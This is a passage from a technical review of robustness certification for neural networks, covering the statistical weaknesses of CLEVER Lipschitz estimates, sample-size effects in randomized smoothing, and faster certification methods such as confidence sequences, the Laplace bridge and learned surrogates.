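| 50 | 0.09 | 0.76L | 5L | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.67L | none | 0 to 1.5 |

With ten batches, an ordinary sampling error is enough to make the estimate of ξ positive, which implies a distribution with no upper limit. A program that fits only reverse Weibull distributions can then improve the fit only by increasing the end point, scale and shape together towards infinity. This is a likely cause of the diverging fits that Weng and Zhang describe in their script. The estimated Lipschitz constant becomes enormous and the score falls to nearly zero.

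The fit can also fail in the opposite direction. Richard Smith showed in 1985 that maximum likelihood behaves irregularly when a distribution's end point is unknown. In the notation used here, the usual theory holds only if c_W is above 2. If c_W is below 1, the fitted density rises without limit at the end point. An optimiser can then make the likelihood arbitrarily large by placing the end point just above the largest observed maximum. The estimate is then that maximum, and the radius has the same upward bias as plain sampling.

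*Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) similarly warns that estimates of ξ from small samples may be unstable when ξ is negative, which is the case CLEVER assumes. The paper uses extreme-value theory to set thresholds for classifiers that must almost never miss a positive case.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives little protection against a bad fit. With ten maxima, it rejects a fit at the 5 percent level only if the fitted and observed distributions differ by more than about 41 percentage points somewhere. Even 500 maxima are too few to check the end point. With that many, the test usually detects only gaps above 6 percentage points, but in the example the correct distribution differs by at most 2.5 points from a Gumbel distribution with the same μ and σ, which has no end point.

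The split between N_b and N_s matters too. With 100 gradients, ten batches of ten give only ten maxima from which to estimate three parameters. The limit theorem describes maxima of large batches, and ten points per batch may be too few for it to apply. Two batches of 50 would bring each maximum closer to L, but two maxima are too few to fit three parameters. With so few gradients, taking the largest of all the norms at least gives an error of known direction, since it can only underestimate L.

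### The sweep over the number of batches

Weng and colleagues computed ℓ2 scores with N_b = 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches, keeping N_s at 1,024 and using all three kinds of target class. They found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a reasonably accurate estimate on the three ImageNet networks. On most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using fewer batches changed the scores only slightly.

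The exception was the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, where more batches reportedly improved the estimate. It also had the lowest share of good Weibull fits, and its average scores were larger than the attack distances even with 500 batches. The cap on each unit's output may be part of the reason. A unit at its cap passes no gradient, so points where many units are capped would have small gradients, and steep points would be rarer.

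Weng and colleagues advise starting with a small number of batches, *a*, then trying 2*a*, 4*a* and so on. If the scores stay roughly the same, they conclude that *a* batches are enough.

This is a sensible check on random error, but a stable score can still be wrong, because slow convergence can look like completed convergence over one or two doublings of the sample. In the example with c = 10, if the largest sampled norm is used without a fit, doubling the sample from 51,200 to 102,400 gradients lowers the expected radius by only about 3 percent, yet the radius is still about 43 percent too large.

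The fit reduces this problem when the reverse Weibull distribution is a good approximation. But N_b controls only how many maxima the fit receives, while N_s determines the distribution they come from. If batches of 1,024 are too small for the approximation to hold, adding more batches makes the estimated end point more stable but still wrong. Doubling N_s as well as N_b tests whether the batches are too small. Comparing the scores image by image also helps, since the average can stay the same while individual scores move in opposite directions.

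The smallest setting in the sweep used 51,200 gradients per score, so the sweep does not show what happens with only tens or hundreds. The second CLEVER paper used 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 gradients. On its tanh network, the average first-order scores were 0.024 for the runner-up class and 0.057 for the least likely class, while the attack succeeded at average distances of 0.101 and 0.310. Weng and colleagues did not repeat that experiment with more points, so it does not show how much the scores would have changed with more.

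In their comparison, the first-order and second-order scores for the runner-up class were almost equal on average but differed widely on individual images. The second-order score was on average 58 percent larger on images where it was the higher one, and the first-order score was on average 77 percent larger where it was higher. The two formulas differ, so the scores would disagree somewhat even with exact constants. How much of the gap comes from sampling is unknown.

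### Comparisons with guaranteed constants

The best way to test a sampled Lipschitz constant is to compare it with a proven upper bound. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) computes such a bound by enclosing the gradient over whole boxes of inputs with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. The largest gradient norm in the enclosure is therefore guaranteed to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant.

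A CLEVER estimate above such a bound is too high, and the error must come from the fit, because a correctly computed gradient norm cannot exceed the true constant. An estimate below the bound is harder to judge, since the bound itself may be larger than the true constant. An estimate 1 percent too low would make the radius about 1 percent too large, which would hardly affect a comparison between networks but could make a certificate false.

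Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, LipMIP, computes the Lipschitz constant exactly for ReLU networks. It turns the network and its gradient into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. A standard solver then finds the largest gradient norm in the region. LipMIP covers perturbations measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. If stopped early, it still gives an upper bound on the constant, so the resulting radius may be too small but not too large.

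The method's running time grows exponentially in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis do not expect it to reach large image classifiers. They suggest using its exact results to test faster estimators. To test CLEVER, one could train a small network of the same type as the large one, compute its exact Lipschitz constant, and see how many batches CLEVER needs to estimate it well. The large network may need more batches, because steep points may be much rarer there.

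They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size. This worst-case result rules out a fast deterministic method with a useful guarantee for all ReLU networks, which is why CLEVER and similar estimators rely on assumptions about the network. Good estimates may still be possible for ordinary trained networks.

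### Searching for steep points instead of sampling them

When only a few hundred gradients can be computed, a search for large gradient norms may be more informative than random sampling. Luo and colleagues used an optimiser to move the input towards larger gradient norms when checking the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions. Such a search inside a ball can reach a steep region that uniform sampling would almost never hit.

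Each step of the search takes more computation than an ordinary gradient calculation because it requires the derivative of the gradient norm. The search also needs a smooth network. In a ReLU network the norm is constant within each linear region, so its derivative there is zero and gives the optimiser no direction to move in.

*SCORE* searches for large norms using Langevin sampling, which takes random steps biased towards higher values, and then fits an extreme-value distribution to the results. Successive points of a random walk depend on each other, so the fit rests on further assumptions about the sampling. The largest norm that a search finds is still no larger than L, so a radius computed from it may be too large but is never too small. Searching for a large norm is usually a better test of a claimed CLEVER score than sampling more random points. If the search finds a norm above the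 fitted end point, the score is wrong.

### What a sample does guarantee

A random sample can bound the gradient norm on most of the ball with high confidence, without any assumption about the network. Suppose someone draws N points independently and uniformly from the ball, and the gradient norm exceeds some level on a share v of the ball's volume. The chance that all N points miss that share is (1 − v)^N, which is just under 0.001 when v = 0.01 and N = 688. So, with 99.9 percent confidence, the gradient norm is at most the largest sampled value on at least 99 percent of the ball's volume.

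The table gives the share of the volume that this statement leaves open for other sample sizes, at the same confidence.

| Independent draws | Share of the ball that may be steeper than the largest sampled norm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 6.7% |
| 688 | 1% |
| 6,905 | 0.1% |
| 51,200 | 0.013% |
| 512,000 | 0.0013% |

These numbers are the same for every network and input size. They are based on the number of distinct points, so 500 batches that reuse a pool of 10,240 points count as 10,240 draws, not 512,000. If the software draws points in some other way, the shares refer to that distribution instead of volume.

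The statement does not give a radius, because it places no limit on the gradient in the remaining share of the ball. In high dimensions that share can include everything close to the input. On CIFAR-10, the points within 0.9985R of the centre make up 1 percent of the ball's volume. With R = 5, the guarantee from 688 draws is therefore compatible with a steeper gradient at every point within 4.99 of the image. Increasing the sample to 512,000 draws only reduces this distance to 4.98, while attacks on these networks succeed at distances of a few tenths.

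Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because its radius depends on a probability, which a rare region can barely change.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists the estimation of Lipschitz constants by extreme value theory among the approaches with statistical guarantees, which it defines as quantitative bounds on the error of a claim. But a CLEVER score has no such bound on its error. Goodfellow makes the related point that estimating a bound does not establish one.

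### Goodfellow's staircase

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* describes an extreme case of missed steep regions. Goodfellow starts with an ordinary network g that is easy to attack and places a rounding function h in front of it, giving the model f(x) = g(h(x)). One choice is h(x) = ceil(kx)/k, which rounds each pixel value up to the next of k evenly spaced levels. With k = 255, the steps are as fine as those of an 8-bit image, so rounding hardly affects the model's predictions.

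Between the steps, f is constant, so its gradient is zero. At the steps, f jumps and has no gradient, but a random point lands exactly on a step with probability zero. Every sampled gradient is therefore zero, however many points we draw. The estimated constant is then zero, and the score equals the cap R even though the model is still easy to attack.

A function with jumps is not Lipschitz, so a defender of CLEVER could say that the method does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. Its gradient is zero except on the ramps. If a ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step's width, its slope is 1/δ. Making δ smaller makes the ramps steeper and harder to find by sampling.

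A rough calculation shows that δ must be very small for CLEVER to miss the ramps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a sampled point gives a nonzero gradient if at least one of them falls on a ramp. When δ is tiny, the probability of this is about 3,072δ. If δ is one trillionth, the probability that all 512,000 points of a full CLEVER run miss every ramp is more than 99.8 percent. The ramps in Goodfellow's illustration are a fifth as wide as the steps, which is far too wide for CLEVER to miss on an image, because hundreds of pixel values would fall on ramps at every point.

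So for any number of samples and any probability below 1, some Lipschitz model makes CLEVER fail with at least that probability. For a fixed model, enough samples would eventually land on the ramps, but someone who does not know δ cannot tell how many are enough. Steep regions are much easier to hide when the sample is small. If the gradient is nonzero on 1 percent of the ball, ten draws miss that part about 90 percent of the time.

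The same failure can happen unintentionally. Goodfellow notes that computers round every number, so in practice no function whose output changes is strictly Lipschitz. Sigmoid units, which squeeze their input into the range from 0 to 1, can become so saturated that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER then returns a high score and gives no warning. Comparing the network's outputs at the sampled points would often reveal the problem, because if they differ, the gradient cannot be zero throughout the ball unless the network also has jumps.

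### The reply and what it leaves open

In their second paper, Weng and colleagues replied to Goodfellow that CLEVER is a tool for designers who have full access to the network and know how it processes its input. Such a designer knows about the rounding step and can work around it with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced for attacking defended networks.

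The technique relies on the fact that h(x) is close to x. It works as follows.

1. Draw a point x from the ball and compute the transformed input h(x).
2. Run the network on h(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to h(x) by backpropagation.
4. Use this gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to x, which treats h as the identity function in the backward pass.

They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet and 100 ImageNet images, excluding those the network misclassified. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another applied JPEG compression at 75 percent quality. Each score used 200 batches of 1,024 points. The table gives average ℓ2 values.

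| | Runner-up class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| CLEVER, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER, JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19 to 28 percent. Without the approximation, the 3-bit network would have had a gradient of zero at every sampled point and a score equal to the cap. The reply therefore solves the problem for a known transformation that changes the input only slightly, if the evaluator can remove it from the backward pass.

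The approximation does not make the resulting score a lower bound, even with an exact constant. It measures how quickly g changes as its rounded input moves, but a small change to x can cause a much larger change in h(x). For example, 3-bit reduction sets the lower five bits to zero, so raising a brightness value from 31 to 32 moves the rounded value from 0 to 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising 650 such values by one step each is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.10, about the average score for the runner-up class, but it moves the rounded image by 3.2. An attacker who targets values just below a threshold might succeed with a perturbation much smaller than the score.

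Their answer to numerical saturation is also only partial. They point out that CLEVER uses the logits and so avoids the saturated function at the network's output, but this does not help with units in the hidden layers, which can also saturate. They add that if many random points are sampled, some will probably fall outside a region of masked gradients around the image. That argument depends on a large sample, and it fails if the masking covers nearly the whole ball, as it does with the staircase.

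The remaining disagreement is about who uses the score. A designer who built the network and has no reason to hide anything can often find and remove the cause of masked gradients. A buyer, auditor or regulator who receives the network from someone else may not know which transformations it contains, and training can produce flat regions that can't be traced to a separate component. Goodfellow's objection still applies for those users, even if they increase N_b.

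## What too few samples do to a smoothing radius, and how to need fewer

With fewer noisy copies, the lower confidence bound on p_A usually lies further below the observed share of votes, so the smoothing radius shrinks or CERTIFY abstains. The chance of a false certificate is still at most α. By contrast, a small CLEVER sample can make the radius too large.

At α = 0.001, certifying any radius takes at least ten noisy copies, and with only ten, every vote must go to the candidate class. If that class has a true probability of exactly one half, any positive radius could be false, and the class wins all ten votes with probability 1/1,024, just under 0.001. The error limit is therefore the same for ten votes as for 100,000, but ten unanimous votes certify a radius of only 0.003σ.

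### The largest radius a sample can certify

A class with probability p receives all n votes with probability p^n. When the vote is unanimous, the confidence bound is the value of p for which this equals α, so

bound = α^(1/n) and largest radius = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives the results for α = 0.001, along with the radius when the candidate gets 99 percent of the votes and the share of votes it needs to avoid an abstention.

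| n | Bound, unanimous vote | Largest radius | Radius with 99% of votes | Share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.464 | none | – | – |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | – | 100% |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ | 50.5% |

When 99 percent of the votes agree, 1,000 votes are enough to certify 85 percent of the 2.33σ radius we would get if we knew that p_A was exactly 0.99. Increasing the number of votes from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.08σ to the radius, compared with 0.61σ when the vote is unanimous. Very large samples therefore mainly help inputs whose noisy copies are almost always assigned the same class.

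Solving the formula for n shows that certifying a radius r takes at least ln α / ln Φ(r/σ) samples. At α = 0.001, even if the vote is unanimous, a radius of σ takes 40 samples, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114 and 4σ takes about 218,000. Accepting a higher α increases the largest radius only a little. With 100 samples, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases it from 1.50σ to 1.70σ.

With too few samples, an input with a close vote may get no certificate. If p_A is 0.6, the true probability would give a radius of 0.25σ, but with 100 samples CERTIFY abstains about 87 percent of the time. With 1,000 samples it almost never abstains, but the typical radius is still only about 0.13σ.

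### Shortcuts that break the guarantee

Using the observed share of votes in place of the confidence bound removes the guarantee, and the problem is worst in small samples. An input with p_A = 0.9 should have a radius of 1.28σ, but the classifier assigns all of ten noisy copies to the leading class 35 percent of the time. The observed share is then 1, and the formula returns an infinite radius.

The textbook normal approximation has the same flaw. It estimates the lower bound as p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and z depends on α. If the vote is unanimous, the square root is zero, so the lower bound is 1 and the radius is infinite. The approximation is useful for planning a run but should not be used to compute the certificate.

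Stopping when the radius looks good also breaks the guarantee, and the chance of error grows with the number of checks. By a standard approximation, checking after every vote from the 100th to the 100,000th raises the error probability from 0.1 percent to roughly 3 percent. With no limit on the number of votes, the ordinary bound would eventually exceed p_A with certainty.

### How the average radius depends on n

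Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, derived a formula for the radius that a smaller sample gives up. They start from the normal approximation, which puts the expected bound at about p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). They then insert this into σΦ⁻¹, replace Φ⁻¹ with a simple approximation published by Shore in 1982, and keep only the largest terms. The result is

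average radius with n samples ÷ average radius with unlimited samples ≈ 1 − 1.64·z/√n.

With α = 0.001 and z ≈ 3.29, the formula gives 46 percent of the full radius at n = 100, 83 percent at 1,000, 95 percent at 10,000 and 98 percent at 100,000. Quadrupling the sample halves the shortfall. These percentages don't depend on the noise level σ, because it cancels out.

The formula requires at least 30 samples and assumes that most inputs have a p_A between 0.8 and 1. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the factor 1.64 becomes 2. Inputs with p_A below 0.5 don't affect the ratio, because their radius is zero at any sample size.

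For single inputs, the factor varies more than the formula suggests. The same derivation gives about 1.3 at p_A = 0.95. The factor rises as p_A falls, to about 1.7 at 0.8, 2.5 at 0.7 and 5.0 at 0.6, and also as the votes become nearly unanimous, to about 1.6 at 0.99 and 3 at 0.999. An input with p_A = 0.99999 has a full radius of 4.26σ, but 1,000 samples can certify at most 2.46σ, which is 58 percent of the full radius instead of the 83 percent the formula gives. The formula therefore suits averages over a dataset.

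Seferis and colleagues tested it on the classifiers Cohen and colleagues released, using every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image. The table shows some of the average radii they measured.

| Dataset and σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 1,000 | Loss from 10,000 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 47% |
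| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 45% |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |

They summarise the result as a loss of about 20 percent for 10 to 100 times fewer samples. Whether this holds depends on how many samples remain. Going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 should reduce the radius by about 16 percent according to the formula, which fits the summary. Going from 10,000 to 100 is also a hundredfold reduction, but it shrinks the radius by about half.

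The ImageNet figures are less regular than those for CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, the average radius rises by 28 percent when n goes from 500 to 1,000, although even the radius from a unanimous vote rises by only about 12 percent. Inputs near a tie can gain more, but their radii are too small to change the average much. Sampling alone probably does not explain the 28 percent rise, so the CIFAR-10 percentages are a better guide.

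Certified accuracy also falls when n is small. Under similar assumptions, Seferis and colleagues' formula limits the average loss to about z/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 33 for 100. They measured smaller losses.

They also propose assessing a classifier with as few as 100 samples per input and extrapolating to a larger n. If 100 samples give an average radius of 0.30, the formula predicts about 0.64 for 100,000. The predicted radius can show that a long run would be pointless, but it is not a certificate. Anyone who decides to continue should draw a fresh sample of fixed size for the certificate.

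### Certifying a vision-language model with 100 images

Saving samples matters more when each one takes longer to compute. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Two written answers are rarely identical, so counting each distinct text as a class would leave no majority. They therefore keep the prompt fixed, add noise to the image, and count votes using a second language model's labels of each answer as harmful or harmless. The same approach works if the second model groups answers with the same meaning, or if the vision-language model can only choose from a short list of robot commands.

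The experiments used LLaVA 1.6 as the model, Gemma 2 as the judge, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The prompts asked for harmful content, and the certificate covers changes to the image that might make the model comply. With 100 samples, the average radius was about 60 percent of the average with 1,000 samples and about half the average with 10,000. Certified accuracy with 100 samples was about 10 percent lower than with 1,000 and 15 percent lower than with 10,000.

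On four A100 graphics cards, any number of samples up to about 50 took 1.6 seconds, 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. The time hardly changes for small numbers of samples because the cards can process a small group of images at once. In a busy system, other users' requests would compete for that capacity.

Seferis and colleagues also derived the average-radius formula under weaker conditions. They no longer assume a particular distribution of p_A, and they require most inputs to have a p_A above 0.7 instead of 0.8. But at 0.7 the factor for a single input is already 2.5, so the formula will understate the loss on a dataset with many inputs near that value.

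Mistakes by the judge add a new source of error. Suppose the judge mislabels a share ε of answers, equally often in both directions. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the judge reports q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

When q is above one half and ε is below one half, this p is at least as large as q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that users can ignore the mistakes and use the bound on q directly. This is safer than correcting for a guessed ε. If q is 0.9 and the judge makes no mistakes, assuming ε = 0.05 would wrongly raise the radius from 1.28σ to 1.59σ.

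The conclusion depends on the two kinds of mistake being equally common. If a judge labels 10 percent of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the reverse mistake, a reported harmless share of 0.9 corresponds to a true share of 0.889, and the radius should be 1.22σ rather than 1.28σ. Anyone using this method should therefore measure the judge's two error rates separately.

### Four ways to save samples

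Lin and colleagues compared several faster methods with standard smoothing on A100 GPUs, using σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples. The table shows seconds per image and certified accuracy in percent at radii of 0 and 0.5. The first four rows use networks trained on noisy images, while the Laplace-bridge row uses networks trained without noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10 time | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | ImageNet time | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 |
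|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 9.8 s | 63.4 | 41.4 | 123.5 s | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Input-specific budget | 6.6 s | 61.2 | 39.3 | 109.9 s | 53.6 | 41.0 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.2 s | 63.6 | 40.9 | 24.9 s | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| Learned surrogate, uncalibrated | 0.4 s | 66.4 | 48.1 | 6.2 s | 58.4 | 48.1 |
| Laplace bridge | 0.7 s | 85.4 | 81.1 | 10.8 s | 67.0 | 58.2 |

With 100,000 votes, sampling reduces the average radius by only about 2 percent. A faster method that describes the same smoothed classifier can therefore certify almost no additional images. The uncalibrated surrogate beats standard smoothing by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, so some of its radii are probably too large or belong to a different classifier.

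### Input-specific budgets

In 2022, Chen, Li and colleagues proposed choosing n separately for each input. A small pilot sample gives a rough estimate of p_A. The program then looks up how many samples are needed to keep the radius within a chosen percentage of what the full budget would give. Clear inputs that need no more than a modest sample are given one, and the rest are given more.

Park and colleagues tested a version with a pilot of 100 samples, a maximum of 10,000 and an allowed loss of 1 percent. On four datasets, it averaged between 5,548 and 6,378 passes per input, 36 to 45 percent fewer than the maximum. The reduction is modest because most of the samples go toward the last few percent of the radius. According to the average-radius formula, coming within 5 percent of the 10,000-sample radius takes about 2,800 samples, and coming within 1 percent takes about 7,200.

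The guarantee holds for each input if the program fixes n after the pilot and computes the bound from fresh votes only. If it adds the pilot votes to the final count, the sample size depends on some of the votes it is counting, and the ordinary bound no longer strictly applies.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every vote, and all of these bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so a user can watch the radius and stop sampling at any time. Voráček applied confidence sequences to randomized smoothing in 2024, and Lin and colleagues list his method as a betting version.

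A hypothetical betting game shows how to get such a guarantee. To test whether p_A is above one half, a player starts with one coin and, before each vote, bets part of their money at even odds that the vote will be for class A. If p_A is one half or less, the game does not favour the player, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 1/α coins is at most α. So with α = 0.001, reaching 1,000 coins at any point is valid evidence that p_A is above one half. The test for a target radius r uses Φ(r/σ) in place of one half, with the odds adjusted to match.

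The number of votes then adapts to the input, whereas a fixed sample would have to be large enough for the hardest input. If p_A is 0.9 and the player bets 80 percent of the money each time, the total reaches 1,000 after about 19 votes. If p_A is 0.6, the best fixed bet is 20 percent, and reaching 1,000 takes about 340 votes. Programs do not know p_A, so they have to set each bet from earlier votes.

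Lin and colleagues found that the confidence sequence was eight times as fast as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on ImageNet. At the radii they report, certified accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the standard method. The guarantee still holds for each input, and the method needs no extra training.

Park and colleagues measured a smaller saving with an early-stopping method inspired by Voráček's. It used 6,429 to 7,499 of 10,000 passes on average, with a tolerance of 1 percent. The method checks the votes up to ten times, stops when it predicts that more samples would add little, and then computes an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. That bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so the error probability could be up to ten times the stated α. Computing each bound with α/10 would restore the guarantee.

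### The Laplace bridge

The method of Lin and colleagues, which draws votes from an approximation instead of running the network on noisy images, works in five steps:

1. Run the network once on the clean image, and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in the input.
2. Treat that response as linear, and treat the weights of the final layer as slightly uncertain. Together these give an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise.
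3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, and count how often the leading class has the highest probability.
5. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius from that count.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes far less computation than running a network, so the gain is largest on small devices. SqueezeNet on a Raspberry Pi 4 took 1.4 seconds per image instead of 690.9, and a ResNet-110 on a Jetson Orin Nano took 2.8 seconds instead of 91.8.

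The bound in step 5 covers only the randomness of the draws, and the probability under the Dirichlet can differ from p_A by any amount. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet is close to the approximate Gaussian when the class scores vary little, but they do not bound the error of the linear approximation. The radius does not account for that error or for the difference between the Dirichlet and the Gaussian.

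Their own results suggest that the error is large. For networks trained without noise, standard smoothing certified 8.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0, and the Laplace bridge certified 85.4 percent. With 100,000 votes, standard smoothing misses a true majority only when the vote is very close to a tie. If both results come from the same network, as the set-up implies, then on about 77 percent of the images the Laplace bridge certified a majority that the actual votes did not show. On ImageNet, standard smoothing certified 0.4 percent of images and the Laplace bridge certified 67.0 percent.

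Training on noisy images raised the certified accuracy of standard smoothing from 8.4 to 63.4 percent, but it slightly lowered that of the Laplace bridge. The bridge's certified accuracy should also have risen if it estimated the noisy vote faithfully, so this is further evidence that it does not.

The radii are unlikely to hold for the unsmoothed network either. The Laplace bridge certified 75.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, but attacks on another conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network succeeded at an average distance of about 0.2. The radii are best treated as estimates until someone bounds the approximation error or checks them against real votes and attacks.

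### Learning to predict the vote

A surrogate is a second network that learns to predict the result of the vote from the clean image. Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024. The surrogate is fast to run, but its predictions come with no guarantee, and Lin and colleagues report that preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours.

RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, adds a correction for the surrogate's errors. It first runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the share of votes for each class. It then trains a copy of the base classifier to predict these shares, changing only the final layer.

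The correction comes from conformal calibration. For each image in a separate calibration set, the program subtracts a Clopper–Pearson bound on the predicted class's probability from the surrogate's prediction q_A. It then chooses one number δ at least as large as this difference for most of the images. For a new image, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ), which takes one pass through the surrogate to compute.

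At radius 0, certified accuracy was close to that of standard smoothing with 10,000 samples:

| Dataset | Standard smoothing | RRISE | Queries until RRISE takes less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,000 |

The last column follows from the size of the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so preparing the vote shares takes 500 million passes, and each query saves 9,999 passes. Compared with standard smoothing at 1,000 samples, RRISE needs about 500,000 queries to break even. Against adaptive sampling, Park and colleagues report break-even points of 165,000 to 425,000 queries, but their formula and average pass counts give lower numbers, about 85,000 and 69,000 on CIFAR-10 for the two adaptive methods.

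Much of the preparation may be unnecessary. With 500 noisy copies per training image instead of 10,000, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.38 percent, slightly higher than in the main experiment. Using 500 copies would cut the largest part of that preparation by a factor of 20.

For the accuracy comparison, Park and colleagues set the failure probability to 25 percent for both methods, a much weaker guarantee than the usual 0.1 percent. They also tested RRISE at 10, 5 and 1 percent, and note that stricter settings increase δ and can shrink the radii. Their CIFAR-10 calibration set had 1,000 images, which is too few to reach 0.1 percent. Calibration alone would need at least 1,999 images if it used half of the 0.1 percent.

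Subtracting δ also caps the radius at σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), even if the surrogate predicts a unanimous vote. This cap is 2.33σ for δ = 0.01 and 1.28σ for δ = 0.1. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 comparison was 0.175, or 0.7σ, so the results do not show how well RRISE preserves large radii.

### One input, many inputs and an attacker

CERTIFY's guarantee for each input holds even if an adversary chose the input, as long as the program draws the noise after that choice. Input-specific budgets and confidence sequences keep this property when implemented correctly.

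RRISE's conformal guarantee holds on average over inputs. It requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that swapping a new image with a calibration image would not change any probabilities. At a failure level of 25 percent, up to a quarter of radii could be too large on average, and these could be concentrated in one class or among difficult images. Running the surrogate again on the same image gives the same answer, so rerunning it does not reveal a mistake.

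An attacker's input does not meet this requirement, because the attacker chooses it for its effect on the system. The surrogate is an ordinary network that sees the image without noise, so an attacker can search for a small change that makes it confidently predict the wrong class. The surrogate would then return that class with a positive radius, and the calibration would not prevent this. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when deployment inputs differ from the calibration images, and suggest monitoring and recalibration, but neither would reliably stop an attack designed for a single image.

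A correct radius for the original image means only that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball. The deployed system returns the surrogate's answer, which can change within that ball. To get the certified protection, the system has to take a vote over noisy copies of the image it receives. PREDICT needs far fewer copies for this than a certificate does.

Early stopping lets an attacker slow the system down. A perturbation that pushes the vote close to a tie makes the program use many more samples before it stops. The certificate remains valid. To limit the delay, the system needs a maximum number of samples after which it abstains.

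## Choosing a method and checking a reported radius

Someone choosing among CLEVER, randomized smoothing and a deterministic Lipschitz bound can ask six questions. They start with what the radius has to mean, because the answers can rule a method out, and end with access and compute.

| Question | Answer | Methods that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone rely on the radius as a guarantee? | Yes | Smoothing, deterministic bound |
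| | No, it only ranks models | CLEVER, alongside an attack |
| Must it describe the base classifier? | Yes | CLEVER, deterministic bound |
| | No | Smoothing as well |
| Which norm? | ℓ2 | All three |
| | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | CLEVER, or a deterministic bound for that norm |
| Are gradients available? | No | Smoothing |
| Can the model be trained on noise? | No | Smoothing with a denoiser, CLEVER |
| How many passes per input? | One | A network built with a known constant |
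| | 1,000 to 100,000 | Smoothing |
| | 50,000 gradients or more | CLEVER |

### A guarantee or a ranking

CLEVER is unsuitable when a decision depends on the radius being correct, because no setting of N_b and N_s gives a known limit on the chance that its score is wrong. With smoothing, the user sets a limit α on that chance, and lowering it takes little extra work. Certifying a radius of 2σ from a unanimous vote takes 301 samples at α = 0.001 and 601 at α = 0.000001.

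Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even an error rate below 0.1 percent rules out smoothing where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing the rate takes significantly more noisy images. The calculation above weakens the second point, since a thousandfold reduction in the error rate only doubles the number of noisy images. The first point holds because α can never be zero, and an absolute guarantee therefore requires a deterministic bound.

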